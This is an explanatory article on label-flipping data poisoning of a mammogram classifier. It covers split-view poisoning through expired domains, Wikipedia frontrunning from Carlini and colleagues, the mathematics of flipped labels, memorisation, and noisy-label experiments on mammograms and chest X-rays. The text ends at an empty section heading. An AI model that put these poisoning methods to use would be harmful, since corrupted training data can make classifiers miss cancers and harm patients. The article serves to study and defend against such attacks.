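# Label-flipping data poisoning in medical imaging: what happens when a mammogram classifier is trained on cancers labelled as normal

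## What is the mammogram example, and where does it come from?

Label flipping corrupts a machine-learning system by giving some of its training examples the wrong labels, without changing the examples themselves. One illustration involves a mammogram classifier, a program that learns from breast X-rays people have already labelled and then sorts new ones into "cancer" and "non-cancer". Suppose someone adds images of tumours to the training set under the label "non-cancerous". The classifier learns from these images as it does from the rest, and in use it begins to miss tumours of that sort.

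The mammogram example comes from the journalist Bob Yirka, who used it in a March 2023 article for the technology-news site TechXplore to explain the findings of *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), by Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues. Mammograms do not appear in the paper. The first edition, which was in circulation when Yirka wrote, describes both of its attacks without medical images, and the revised edition, for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, contains nothing on them. The paper is evidence about whether an outsider can get bad data into a training set, not about whether mislabelled tumours produce a classifier that misses cancers.

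### Bad data from the open web

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data to change what a model learns. Carlini and colleagues point out that a very large literature on the damage from poisoning starts from the assumption that an attacker can alter the training data. They examined whether that assumption holds and found two ways an attacker could alter the data.

One of them works because many large image datasets contain only web addresses, each with a caption or label. The maintainer publishes the list, and every developer who wants the dataset downloads the pictures from those addresses, sometimes years later. By then, some of the domain names have lapsed because their owners stopped paying for them. Anyone can buy such a domain and put a different picture at the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, since the developer receives a different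 picture from the one the maintainer saw.

For $60, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of some 400 million captioned images. That comes to about 40,000 pictures. For $1,000, the share ranged from at least 0.01% of LAION-2B-en, which has over two billion entries, to at least 0.61% of FaceScrub, a much older set of about 100,000 celebrity faces. (The first edition used a budget of $10,000, which bought between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten datasets it covered.) Older lists tend to be easier targets because more of their domains have lapsed, and people still download them. The researchers bought six expired domains per dataset, logged the requests, and counted over 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. They answered every request with an error message and poisoned nothing. They also searched two of the datasets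 for signs that someone else had already carried out the attack, and found none.

The other attack relies on timing. Developers who train on Wikipedia use snapshots of it, which the English edition produces twice a month by copying its articles in a fixed order. An outsider can therefore predict when an article will be copied, usually to within about half an hour. A vandal who edits the article just before then gets the edit into the snapshot, where it stays even if an editor soon removes it from the live page. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning and estimate that it could poison 6.5% of articles in English Wikipedia and between 0.95% and 25.3% in other language editions. They calculated these figures from edit histories and did not edit any articles themselves. They concede that a real attacker would poison far fewer articles because of blocked accounts and limits on the rate of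 editing.

Only one of the researchers' experiments comes near the mammogram example. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they took a word, for example "apple", and replaced 1,000 images whose captions contained it (0.00025% of the dataset) with a single unrelated picture. They did the same for nine other words, trained a model on the result, and found that it assigned the chosen picture to the chosen word in 60% of cases. In a parallel test, they tried to make an image generator's safety filter treat harmless pictures as explicit, and succeeded for 90% of them.

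The attacker in these experiments could not edit the captions, so he changed the pictures they were attached to, whereas label flipping changes the labels themselves. This makes no difference to training, because a tumour paired with the word "normal" has the same effect however the pair was made. But access is quite different, since mammogram archives mostly sit inside hospitals and an attacker cannot reach their labels by buying a lapsed domain. A more serious gap is that the thousand planted copies all showed one picture, and the test used that same picture. A classifier that misses "such tumours" has to extend its error from the tumours in the training set to new tumours in other women, which Carlini and colleagues did not test.

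The proposed remedy for swapped pictures does not protect against label flipping. A maintainer can publish a cryptographic hash of every image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all, and the maintainers of six datasets now do so. Flipping a label leaves the image unchanged, so its hash still matches. The check also rejects images with harmless changes. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes.

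### How a mammogram classifier works

The example comes from *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021), which describes a classifier built from 4,346 mammogram images of 1,284 women at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. Each image carried a label. Biopsies had confirmed cancer in 366 of the women, and doctors had judged the other 918, including some with benign findings, to be free of it. The team used images from 80% of the women for training, 10% for tuning the model during training and 10% for the final test. They divided the data by patient so that no woman's images could appear in more than one of these sets, which could have made the test too easy.

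The classifier is a neural network, which uses arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers to turn the pixels of an image into a score, in this example between 0 and 1. Training roughly consists of comparing each image's score with its label and adjusting the numbers slightly. If the label is "cancer" and the score is low, the adjustment raises the score for that image; if the label is "non-cancer", it lowers the score. The procedure goes through the whole set of images many times. Nothing in it checks the label against the woman's actual condition, so a tumour labelled "non-cancer" pushes the scores of similar tumours down as strongly as a correct label would have pushed them up.

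Someone has to choose a decision threshold, the score above which the system flags an image. Zhou and colleagues used 0.5. At that threshold, their classifier flagged 44 of the 74 cancer images in the test and passed 319 of the 364 others as normal.

Sensitivity is the share of real cancers that a classifier flags, and specificity is the share of cancer-free examinations that it passes as normal. Zhou and colleagues' classifier had a sensitivity of 59.5% and a specificity of 87.6%. Cancer is much rarer in screening than in their data, so an invented set of 1,000 examinations, ten of them with cancer, better shows what these measures mean in practice.

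| | Flagged | Passed as normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| No cancer | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity here is 8 out of 10, or 80%, and specificity is 891 out of 990, or 90%. Accuracy, the share of all examinations that the classifier gets right, is 89.9%. But a classifier that flagged nobody would be 99% accurate while missing every cancer. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure when cancers are rare, and sensitivity is the important one in the mammogram example. If a classifier learns to label tumours as normal, women in the top row move from the left-hand column to the middle one, which lowers sensitivity.

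Lowering the threshold can raise sensitivity, but it also produces more false alarms. Researchers use the AUC ("area under the curve") to compare classifiers without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen non-cancer. The 10 cancers and 990 non-cancers in the table form 9,900 such pairs, so an AUC of 0.9 would mean that the cancer scores higher in 8,910 of them. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Zhou and colleagues measured 0.82. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, it stays the same if every score drops by the same amount, even though fewer cancers then clear the threshold.

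Two ways of counting wrong labels give very different figures for the same thousand examinations. Suppose the examinations form a training set, and two of the ten cancers are labelled "non-cancer". The flip rate, the share of training cancers with the wrong label, is then 20%. The poisoning rate, the share of the whole training set that is corrupt, is 0.2%. The poisoning rate alone makes the corruption sound trivial, and a reader who sees only the flip rate may think the attacker had to rewrite a fifth of the archive.

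### What label flipping is, and what it is not

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The March 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), classifies attacks partly by the stage at which the attacker intervenes. Poisoning happens during training, whereas evasion happens when the finished model is in use and the attacker feeds it a doctored input without changing the model itself.

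Label flipping is about the simplest form of poisoning. The attacker needs no special software and doesn't alter any images. The NIST taxonomy divides poisoning into four kinds. Availability poisoning harms a model's performance in general, targeted poisoning harms it for chosen cases, backdoor poisoning plants a hidden trigger, and model poisoning tampers with the model directly. These categories mostly describe what the attacker achieves, whereas label flipping is a method, so it can fit more than one of them. Mislabelling some cancers of every kind would be closest to availability poisoning, while mislabelling only one tumour type, or only the cancers of one group of patients, would be targeted poisoning. In the mammogram example, labels are flipped in only one direction, from cancer to "non-cancer".

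Poisoning implies intent, but a clerk who enters the wrong code or a doctor who misreads a biopsy report can produce the same wrong label. Researchers use the term "label noise" for wrong labels from any cause. If the same labels are wrong, the resulting classifier is the same whether the errors were deliberate or accidental, but an attacker can choose which labels to change.

Unlike plain label flipping, a backdoor needs a trigger. Suppose some of the tumour images in a training set have a small white square in one corner, and only those tumour images are labelled "non-cancer". The classifier may then learn to flag tumours except when the square is present. To exploit this, the attacker must later get the square into a patient's image. After label flipping, the attacker has nothing further to do, because the tumour itself triggers the error in any patient whose tumour resembles the mislabelled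 ones.

Evasion is easy to confuse with the mammogram example because Zhou and colleagues also used mammograms to demonstrate it, in their study's main experiment. They trained their classifier on correct labels, then built two image generators with a generative adversarial network. This method trains one neural network to produce fake images and another to tell them from real ones, until the fakes become hard to spot. One generator removed cancerous tissue from images of women with cancer, and the other added cancerous tissue to images of healthy breasts. UPMC (2021), the medical centre whose patients' mammograms the team used, suggested in its press release that someone might do this to defraud insurers or influence the outcome of a clinical trial.

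Of the 44 cancer images that the classifier had flagged correctly, 42 (95.5%) passed as normal after the generator removed the cancer. Of the 319 normal images that it had passed correctly, it flagged 209 (65.5%) after the generator added a cancer. The figure usually cited from the study, 69.1%, combines the two results (251 of 363) and covers only images that the classifier had originally got right. The 95.5% rate for removed cancers is the relevant one for missed cancers.

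The word "fooled" is slightly odd here. If a generator has really removed the tumour from an image, a classifier that finds no tumour has classified the image correctly, though the image misrepresents the patient. After label flipping, the tumour is still visible, but the classifier labels the image normal.

The difference also matters for the human reader. Zhou and colleagues asked five breast-imaging specialists, with experience from under a year to 14 years, to judge whether images were real or fake, but not to make a diagnosis. Individual specialists spotted between 29% and 71% of the fakes. Between tests, they studied 100 real images next to their faked versions, which made two of the five significantly worse at recognising real images. Radiologists therefore can't be relied on to detect doctored images. The study doesn't show whether they would be better at catching the mistakes of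 a badly trained classifier, since the images they see in that case are genuine.

Zhou and colleagues do write of "flipped labels", which adds to the confusion. They mean the labels used to score the classifier on fake test images, where a cancer image with its tumour removed counts as "negative". They did not corrupt any of the labels that the classifier learned from.

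## How does a wrong label make a classifier miss a tumour?

A tumour labelled "non-cancer" pushes the classifier's score down during training when it should go up. This push tends to be large, as the arithmetic of a single training step shows.

### One training step

The classifier gives each image a score p between 0 and 1, and the image's label y is 1 for "cancer" and 0 for "non-cancer". Classifiers of this kind usually learn by reducing the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p when y = 1 and −log(1 − p) when y = 0. The loss is close to zero when the score is close to the label, and it rises without limit as the score approaches the opposite end of the scale.

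The last layer of the network outputs a number z, which can take any value, and the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts it to a number p between 0 and 1. The slope of the penalty with respect to z, called the gradient, is p − y. Training moves z in the direction opposite to the gradient, by an amount proportional to the gradient's size.

If the network already scores a tumour at 0.95, the right label gives a gradient of 0.95 − 1 = −0.05, which nudges the score up. The wrong label gives 0.95 − 0 = 0.95, which pulls the score down 19 times as hard. The formula does not discount implausible labels. A wrong label pulls harder on images that plainly show cancer, because those images have higher scores.

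A wrong label on one image changes the scores of others because the same weights produce every score. Suppose a network has a single weight of 3, which it multiplies by the spikiness of a lump's edge, measured from 0 to 1, to get z. A lump with spikiness 1 then scores 0.953. One training step on that lump with the label "non-cancer" and a step size of 0.1 lowers the weight to 2.905, so any equally spiky lump in a future patient scores 0.948. The same step with the right label would have raised the weight only to 3.005. Lumps with perfectly smooth edges keep their old scores because their spikiness is 0. A real network has millions of weights and forms its own features during training, but a wrong label still mostly affects images that share features with the mislabelled one.

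As the score drops, the wrong labels pull it down less and the right ones pull it up more, until the two balance and the score stops falling. Suppose a training set contains ten tumours so alike that the network gives them all the same score, and two of them are labelled "non-cancer". At a score of 0.95, the two wrong labels pull down with a total force of 1.9 and the eight right ones pull up with a total of 0.4. At 0.8, both totals are 1.6 and the score settles. If a fraction r of the labels is flipped, the pulls balance at the score p where r × p = (1 − r) × (1 − p), which gives p = 1 − r.

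A score of 0.8 is well above a decision threshold of 0.5, so the classifier still flags these tumours and new ones like them. If six of the ten were wrongly labelled normal, the score would settle at 0.4 and the classifier would classify all tumours of this kind as normal.

### How flipped labels move the threshold

Most tumours are harder to recognise than these ten. Many cancers look like benign lumps, so even a perfect classifier could only give the probability that an image shows cancer. We write this true probability as η (eta). If 60 out of 100 images that look alike come from women with cancer, η is 0.6 for each of them.

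One-sided flipping at rate r relabels a share r of those 60 cancers as normal. The share of the 100 still labelled "cancer" is then (1 − r)η, and cross-entropy training drives the score to that value. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags an image when (1 − r)η exceeds 0.5, or equivalently when η exceeds 0.5/(1 − r). The true probability of cancer must therefore exceed 0.625 if 20% of cancers are flipped, and about 0.83 if 40% are. If at least half of the cancers are flipped, even an image that certainly shows cancer scores no more than 0.5, so the classifier flags nothing.

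The classifier therefore misses the doubtful cases first. At a flip rate of 20%, it misses cancers whose true probability, given the image, is between 0.5 and 0.625, but it still detects the more obvious ones.

The same reasoning works for any threshold t. If a fraction r of the cancers is flipped, the corrupted classifier behaves like one trained on correct labels with a threshold of t/(1 − r). It stops flagging anything when r reaches 1 − t, which is one half only when the threshold is 0.5. Screening systems may well use much lower thresholds, since cancers are rare and missing one can do serious harm. At a threshold of 0.1, flipping 20% of the cancers raises the effective threshold only to 0.125, and the classifier flags nothing only once 90% are flipped.

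In *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), Natarajan and colleagues proved a more general version of this result, in which each class has its own flip rate. The best possible classifier for the corrupted labels differs from the best one for the true labels only in where it places the threshold on η. The proof assumes that every cancer is equally likely to lose its label, whatever it looks like. It also describes an ideal classifier, which a sufficiently flexible method would approach with unlimited data.

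### Adding mislabelled tumours instead

In Bob Yirka's original example, the attacker adds mislabelled tumour images without changing the existing labels. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) regard adding data as the more realistic threat, because changing existing data normally means breaking into the developer's database.

If the attacker adds mislabelled tumours of the same kinds as the rest, the classifier learns a score of η/(1 + kη), where η is the original share of cancers among images that look alike and k is the number of mislabelled cancers added for every correctly labelled one. For example, if 40 of 80 similar images show cancer, η is 0.5. With k at 0.25, the attacker adds ten more tumours of this appearance under the label "non-cancer". The set now holds 90 such images, of which 40 are labelled "cancer", so the classifier learns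 a score of 40/90, or 0.44.

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags an image if η exceeds 1/(2 − k), so it flags no images when k reaches 1, with one mislabelled cancer for every correctly labelled one. The flip rate here equals k/(1 + k), so this is again a flip rate of 50%. Below that point, adding mislabelled tumours does less harm than flipping labels at the same flip rate, because flipping also removes correctly labelled cancers. In the group of 80, flipping 20% of the cancers would have left 32 of the 80 images labelled "cancer", a score of 0.40 instead of 0.44.

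| Flip rate | Added cancers per correct one (k) | Score of an unmistakable cancer | True probability needed at threshold 0.5, labels flipped | The same, mislabelled cancers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.625 | 0.57 |
| 40% | 0.67 | 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 | Flags nothing | Flags nothing |

### Errors in both directions

Now suppose a careless clerk mislabels 20% of the cancers and 20% of the non-cancers. An image then carries the label "cancer" with probability 0.8η + 0.2(1 − η) = 0.2 + 0.6η. An unmistakable cancer scores 0.8, an unmistakably healthy breast scores 0.2, and an image with an even chance of cancer still scores 0.5. The errors move the other scores closer to 0.5, but don't move any image across it.

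Natarajan and colleagues' formula gives a threshold of 0.5 whenever the two flip rates are equal and below one half. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, extended this result to errors that are more common on some images than on others. The threshold is still 0.5, provided that each image's chance of being mislabelled is below one half and would be the same whether or not the image showed a cancer.

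The same paper shows that this protection does not hold at any other threshold. If the clinic in the clerk's case flags images above 0.1, it will flag every woman it examines, because no score can fall below 0.2. To make the same decisions as before, the clinic would have to raise its threshold to 0.26. So symmetric errors cause false alarms at low thresholds, whereas one-sided flipping from cancer to "non-cancer" causes missed cancers at every threshold. We may therefore learn little about the mammogram example from studies that test a classifier by scrambling labels at random in both directions.

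### Why the ranking can survive

One-sided flipping at a uniform rate lowers every score by the same proportion. At a flip rate of 40%, three images with true probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 would score 0.54, 0.36 and 0.18. Only the first is still above the 0.5 threshold, but the AUC is unchanged because the images are still in the same order. At a flip rate above 50%, this ideal classifier would flag no cancers but could still have a perfect AUC.

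The lost sensitivity is also easy to recover by lowering the threshold. In this example, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 restores every decision the classifier would have made after training on correct labels. A developer who doesn't know the flip rate can lower the threshold until the classifier reaches the sensitivity it should have on a small set of images whose labels are certain.

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, put the immunity of the AUC on a general footing. They treat a corrupted training set as two impure pools. A share α of the pool labelled "cancer" is really cancer-free, and a share β of the pool labelled "non-cancer" is really cancer. For any way of scoring the images, they proved that

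AUC on corrupted labels = (1 − α − β) × AUC on true labels + (α + β)/2.

This is a straight line that slopes upwards as long as α and β add up to less than 1, so the scoring that does best on the corrupted labels also does best on the true labels. The theorem covers both the flipped and the added tumours, since in both cases the "cancer" pool contains only cancers and some cancers are in the "normal" pool.

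They proved the same for the balanced error, the average of the error rates on cancers and on non-cancers. The best threshold for that measure is the share of training images labelled "cancer". One-sided flipping lowers this share and the scores by the same proportion, so a developer who follows the rule gets the right threshold without knowing about the tampering. A fixed threshold of 0.5, such as Zhou and colleagues used for their mammogram classifier, does not adjust for the flips. Menon and colleagues also proved that the balanced error is essentially the only measure of its kind that lets a developer ignore arbitrary corruption of the two pools.

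The theory assumes unlimited data, so the researchers also tested it on ordinary datasets, none of them medical, and averaged the results over 100 random corruptions of each. On a set of emails to be sorted into spam and non-spam, the AUC was 2.49 percentage points short of a perfect score with clean labels and 2.67 points short after 10% of the positive labels were flipped. With 20% of positives and 40% of negatives flipped, the shortfall was 4.91 points. On handwritten digits, the corresponding shortfalls were 0.92, 0.95 and 1.17 points. Light one-sided flipping thus had almost no effect on the AUC, but heavy errors in both directions lowered it more, especially on the smaller datasets. This matters in practice because cancers are scarce in screening data. If two of only ten cancers are mislabelled, the classifier has eight correct examples to learn from, and its ranking may suffer for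 that reason alone.

The straight-line theorem also leaves a technical gap, because it concerns the ranking itself, while networks train on a smooth substitute such as cross-entropy. Menon and colleagues address this with a bound showing that the ranking approaches the best possible one as the learned scores approach the true probabilities of the corrupted labels, but a limited network may never get that close. Unlike cross-entropy, some loss functions have penalties for the two possible labels that always add up to the same total. *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021) reports that experiments have found these can perform significantly better on corrupted labels.

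### Two tumour types, one of them mislabelled

So far, every cancer has had the same chance of being labelled normal. But an attacker can target certain kinds of cancer, and honest mistakes can also be more common for some kinds than for others. In their 2016 paper, Menon and colleagues give a formula for flip rates that vary with the image. When only cancers are mislabelled, the probability that image x is labelled cancer is (1 − r(x))η(x), where η(x) is the probability that the image shows cancer and r(x) is the flip rate for cancers that look like it. Scores therefore shrink by a larger fraction for some kinds of image than for others.

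An invented training set of 1,000 images shows the effect. It contains two well-defined types of tumour (spiky masses and clusters of calcium specks), some doubtful shadows and many clear images. A few harmless findings look just like each type of tumour. Someone labels 60 of the 230 cancers "non-cancer". These 60 are either spread evenly across all the cancers or taken only from the calcium clusters.

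| Group | Images | Cancers | Score after correct labels | Score after 60 flips, spread evenly | Score after 60 flips, all in calcium specks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiky masses | 100 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Calcium specks | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| Doubtful shadows | 200 | 60 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Clear images | 600 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With correct labels and a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags the first two groups, spiky masses and calcium specks. It catches 170 of the 230 cancers and raises 30 false alarms. Spreading 60 wrong labels evenly across the cancers doesn't change any decision, although more than a quarter of the cancers are then mislabelled. Concentrating them on the calcium specks makes the classifier miss all 80 cancers of that type, while it still flags spiky masses as before. Even 31 wrong labels would have been enough, because they would have lowered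 the score for calcium specks to 0.49.

Changing the threshold doesn't fix this, because the doubtful shadows now score higher than the calcium specks, though they are much less likely to be cancer. A threshold of 0.25 flags the shadows but still misses the specks. A threshold of 0.15 flags both, but false alarms rise from 10 to 170. When trained on correct labels, the classifier flagged the specks without flagging the shadows, and no threshold can now achieve that.

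The AUC is no longer unaffected by the wrong labels and falls from 0.955 to 0.898. This fall looks modest next to the collapse for one tumour type because the other cancers still rank above nearly all the healthy images. To undo the damage, someone would have to divide each score by 1 − r(x), which requires knowing which kinds of tumour had lost their labels and how often.

Menon and colleagues proved that the ranking survives a broad class of errors that depend on appearance, in which mistakes are most common on the most ambiguous images and become rarer as the answer becomes clearer. For one-sided flipping, the main requirement is that the flip rate never rises as the signs of cancer get plainer. A reader who overlooks faint tumours but rarely obvious ones would roughly satisfy this, whereas a rule that flips the labels of one tumour type, however obvious, does not. Ten years later, *Bayes-Optimal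 BER and AUC* (2026), which estimates the best balanced error and AUC that any classifier could reach on a given problem, still leaves out such arbitrary corruption. Recovering the true probability for each image would take some outside knowledge of how the errors arose.

### When the network memorises the wrong labels

The formulas also assume that the classifier averages over images that look alike. A real network learns from a few thousand images, no two identical, and has enough adjustable numbers to fit each label separately. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that networks can fit even pure noise, but their result did not show whether networks also memorise real data.

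Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, concluded that a network first learns simple patterns that many images share and memorises individual examples afterwards. In one experiment they trained a network 100 times from different random starting points, stopping each time after a single pass through the data. With real images, the network got many of the same ones right, or the same ones wrong, almost every time. When they replaced the images with random noise, the examples differed much less in how often the network got them right.

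*How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) describes the two phases in more detail. In the first, correctly labelled examples dominate the gradient, and the network often gives the true answer even for training images that carry a wrong label. In the second, it fits the wrong labels too and loses some of its earlier accuracy. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) suggests that the phases occur in this order because corrections from wrong labels point in inconsistent directions and partly cancel, while those from a shared pattern add up. Methods for training on unreliable labels, such as *ChronoSelect* (2025), now commonly build on this finding.

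This delay may not occur in the mammogram example, because the explanation for it assumes scattered errors. If all the wrong labels are on one type of tumour and all say "non-cancer", their corrections push the network in the same direction and add up, as they would for any other pattern. In the invented training set, three quarters of the cancers among the calcium specks carried the wrong label, so "non-cancer" is the general pattern for that group and a network would probably learn it early. Networks also seem to resist honest human errors less well than random ones. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) used labels from real annotators for a standard set of small photographs, and found that networks memorised human errors more easily than random flips because people tend to mislabel misleading or ambiguous images.

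A network that memorises wrong labels can make the same errors on new images. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) showed this in *Distributional Generalization*, with an experiment very close to the example of the two tumour types. They labelled 50,000 small photographs "animal" or "object", then changed the label to "object" on 30% of the cats, which corrupted only 3% of the training set. They then trained a network until it made no errors on the training labels, including the wrong ones. On new photographs, it called roughly 30% of the cats objects and handled other animals largely as before, even though the labels had never identified which animals were cats.

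The averaging argument predicts instead that, at a flip rate of 30%, cats should settle at a score of about 0.7 and the classifier should still recognise nearly all of them. Memorisation removes this protection, as happens in a very simple classifier that gives each new image the label of the most similar training image. If 30% of the training cats are mislabelled, about 30% of new cats will have a mislabelled cat as their nearest match and get the wrong label too. Nakkiran and Bansal proved their conjectures for this simple method but rely on experiments for neural networks. They don't expect more data to solve the problem as long as the network still fits every training label.

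If wrong labels affect tumour detection as they affected cat recognition in the experiment, the damage would begin with the first few wrong labels and grow with the flip rate, rather than appearing only once the scores fell below a threshold. But the experiment used photographs rather than mammograms, and it recorded only the network's final answers, so we can't tell whether a lower threshold would have recovered the missed cats.

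Other evidence suggests that memorisation can be fairly harmless. *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) cites several theoretical studies in which fitting wrong labels hardly affects the error on new data, though only in specific settings. In *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note that large networks can memorise poisoned examples and still perform almost as well on the rest. Lu and colleagues found that deep networks seem to withstand plain label flipping. These observations mostly concern overall accuracy, which would barely fall if a classifier missed one type of tumour. In the cat experiment, misclassifying 30% of cats adds about three percentage points to the total error.

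## How much worse did real classifiers get when their training labels were corrupted?

When some cancers are mislabelled, a network that averages over similar images should make different errors from one that memorises each image. Experiments on medical data give only limited evidence of which is closer to practice, because most flip labels at random in both directions, few use mammograms, and some of the best-known figures are weaker than they first appear.

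### Mammograms

A group at the University of Michigan came closest to the mammogram example when it trained neural networks to tell malignant from benign breast masses on data it had partly corrupted on purpose. Its first experiments used 2,454 lesions from 2,242 mammogram views. The group took a network already trained to sort everyday photographs and retrained it on the masses. This method, called transfer learning, is common where medical images are scarce. The group varied the amount of label corruption and, in other runs, scrambled the pixels, and the network memorised the corrupted examples.

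Samala, Chan and colleagues (2020) continued this work in *Generalization error analysis for deep convolutional neural network with transfer learning*. They varied the proportion of corrupted data to shift the balance between learning and memorisation, then compared the AUC on training and test cases and measured how far the network's weights had moved. They concluded that developers need to adapt transfer learning to the size and quality of the training set, or the network will memorise too much and generalise badly. Wei, Deng and colleagues (2024) reviewed 60 papers in *Deep learning with noisy labels in medical prediction problems* and reported that wrong labels on as little as 10% of the training data can greatly increase the generalisation error.

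Generalisation error is the gap between a network's performance on its training images and its performance on new ones. It suits a study of memorisation, but it can't be converted into a number of missed cancers, because the gap may widen either when the network does worse on new images or when it fits the training images more closely. The task also differed from screening, where most images show no mass. Every image in these experiments contained a mass, and a wrong label marked a malignant mass as benign. The Michigan experiments are good evidence that networks memorise wrong labels on mammograms, as they do on photographs, but they don't show how those labels affect sensitivity.

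A second mammogram experiment corrupted the labels for tumour position but not those for diagnosis. In *Breast Mass Detection with Faster R-CNN*, Famouri, Morra and colleagues (2021) trained a detector, a network that has to find masses as well as recognise them, on 1,316 views of masses from 550 patients. Experts had outlined each mass, which gave the team a tight box around it. The team then enlarged the boxes at random, up to six times their original size, to imitate the rough marks radiologists make in daily work.

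A loose box produces wrong labels indirectly. During training, the detector proposes many regions of the image, and a region counts as an example of a mass if it overlaps the box well enough, so healthy tissue inside an oversized box can be labelled as mass. A mass can also be labelled as background. If a box is twice as wide and twice as high as the mass, a region that fits the mass exactly covers only a quarter of the box, and training treats any overlap below 30% as background. Mislabelling healthy tissue as mass was evidently the more common error, since the number of regions counted as mass rose up to eightfold.

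The detector still worked fairly well when the boxes were loose. Famouri and colleagues plotted sensitivity against the number of false alarms per image, up to two, and measured the area under the curve, where a perfect score is 2. It fell from 1.17 with tight boxes to 1.06 with the loosest. The 95% confidence intervals (1.05 to 1.29 and 0.95 to 1.16) overlap, so some of the fall may be chance. When the team changed the matching rule to also favour regions near the centre of the box, the decline disappeared. This is mildly reassuring about sloppy outlines, but every mass in the training set was still marked as a mass, which would not be true after label flipping.

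### Chest X-rays

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks in Labeling Noise*, started with unusually reliable labels. They collected 15,783 chest X-rays from two South Korean hospitals, 7,103 normal and 8,680 with an abnormality such as a nodule or fluid around the lung. A chest radiologist with more than 20 years' experience re-evaluated each image, and the team confirmed each one against the patient's nearest CT scan. For comparison, they drew samples of the same size and mix from two large public collections, one from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the other, CheXpert, from Stanford. Software had extracted the labels in both collections from doctors' written reports.

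The team flipped between 1% and 32% of the training labels at random, in both directions, and trained a 121-layer network at each level to separate normal from abnormal images. It left the test labels unchanged. The table shows how far the AUC fell compared with the network trained on unflipped labels, and a minus sign means the AUC rose.

| Training labels flipped | CT-confirmed images | NIH sample | CheXpert sample |
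|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.080 | −0.012 | −0.005 |
| 2% | 0.097 | −0.020 | 0.003 |
| 4% | 0.107 | −0.041 | 0.005 |
| 8% | 0.118 | 0.031 | 0.048 |
| 16% | 0.197 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| 32% | 0.176 | 0.111 | 0.028 |

The drop in performance became statistically significant when 2% of the training labels were corrupted in the confirmed images (P = .04), but only at 32% in the two public samples. Jang and colleagues concluded that networks are extremely sensitive to label noise, and that the public collections seem tolerant of it only because they already contain many label errors.

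The first of these conclusions is hard to accept. The first 1% of flipped labels lowers performance by 0.08, but going from 1% to 8% lowers it by only another 0.038, and the network does better at 32% than at 16%. In theory, with plenty of data, random flips in both directions shouldn't change the best ranking at all, so the large loss at 1% needs another explanation. Ordinary variation between training runs is an obvious candidate. Jang and colleagues report a single network for each level and compare all six with the same clean run. If that run happened to go well, every measured loss would be inflated. They also stopped training after 20 passes through the data, which they concede was sometimes too few for accuracy to level off, and they call for repeated training in future work.

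The P values don't help much. The team's formula for the uncertainty of an AUC allows only for chance in the selection of test images. For the confirmed test set of roughly 3,300 images, it gives a standard error of about 0.01 at most, so a fall of 0.080 should have been highly significant, but the published P value is .08. For CheXpert, a fall of 0.048 has P = .86, while a smaller fall of 0.028 on the same test set has P < .001. Wei and colleagues repeat the finding that randomly flipping 2% of labels significantly affects accuracy. I would not put much weight on that threshold, though it is plausible that AUC falls as more labels are wrong, as the results on the confirmed images generally suggest.

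The argument about the public collections is better supported, because the team had doctors check the labels. One radiologist read 200 images from each collection twice. For the NIH images, the radiologist agreed with the label 67.5% of the time on the first reading and 65% on the second. For CheXpert, the figures were 81% and 77%. Three physicians who were not radiologists each checked 100 images from each collection. They agreed with 65% to 84% of the NIH labels and 61% to 77% of the CheXpert labels.

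A disagreement does not prove that the label was wrong, since a doctor reading a single X-ray can also make mistakes. But the radiologist's two readings of the NIH images matched each other 92% of the time, so the disagreement with the labels was at least consistent. (The corresponding figure for CheXpert, 56%, must be a mistake, because two readings that match the labels on 81% and 77% of the same images have to match each other on at least 58%.) Jang and colleagues also describe how labelling errors arise. A report on a patient who is still ill may mention "no interval change", meaning no change since the last X-ray, and the software can record that as "no finding". "No finding" rules out only the diseases on the collection's list, so a patient with some other lung disease may carry the same label as a healthy one.

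If a third of the NIH labels are wrong, the team was comparing bad labels with slightly worse ones. Flipping 2% of the labels at random raises the share of errors only from 33.3% to 34%, because some flips correct wrong labels. Flipping 32% raises it only to 44%.

Errors in the test labels would also hide the damage. The straight-line formula from Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, which relates the AUC on corrupted labels to the AUC on true ones, applies to test labels too. If a third of the test images in each class have the wrong label, a true fall of 0.09 in AUC is measured as 0.03. When Jang and colleagues tested the networks against the radiologist's corrected labels instead, those trained on the NIH sample performed badly at every level of flipping, even when no training labels had been flipped.

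### Errors in one direction

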